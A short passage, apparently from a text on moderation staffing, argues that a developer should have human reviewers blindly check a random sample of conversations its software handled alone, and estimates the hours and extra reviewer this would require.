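The developer should also give its reviewers a random sample of the conversations that the software handled alone, and hide the software's verdicts until the reviewers have given their own. Otherwise, nobody would find the errors the software made with high confidence. Checking 5,000 conversations would take 250 hours. Most would be harmless, which would give the reviewers more varied work. But about 33 of the hours would be distressing, so the developer would need an eleventh reviewer to stay within the limit.
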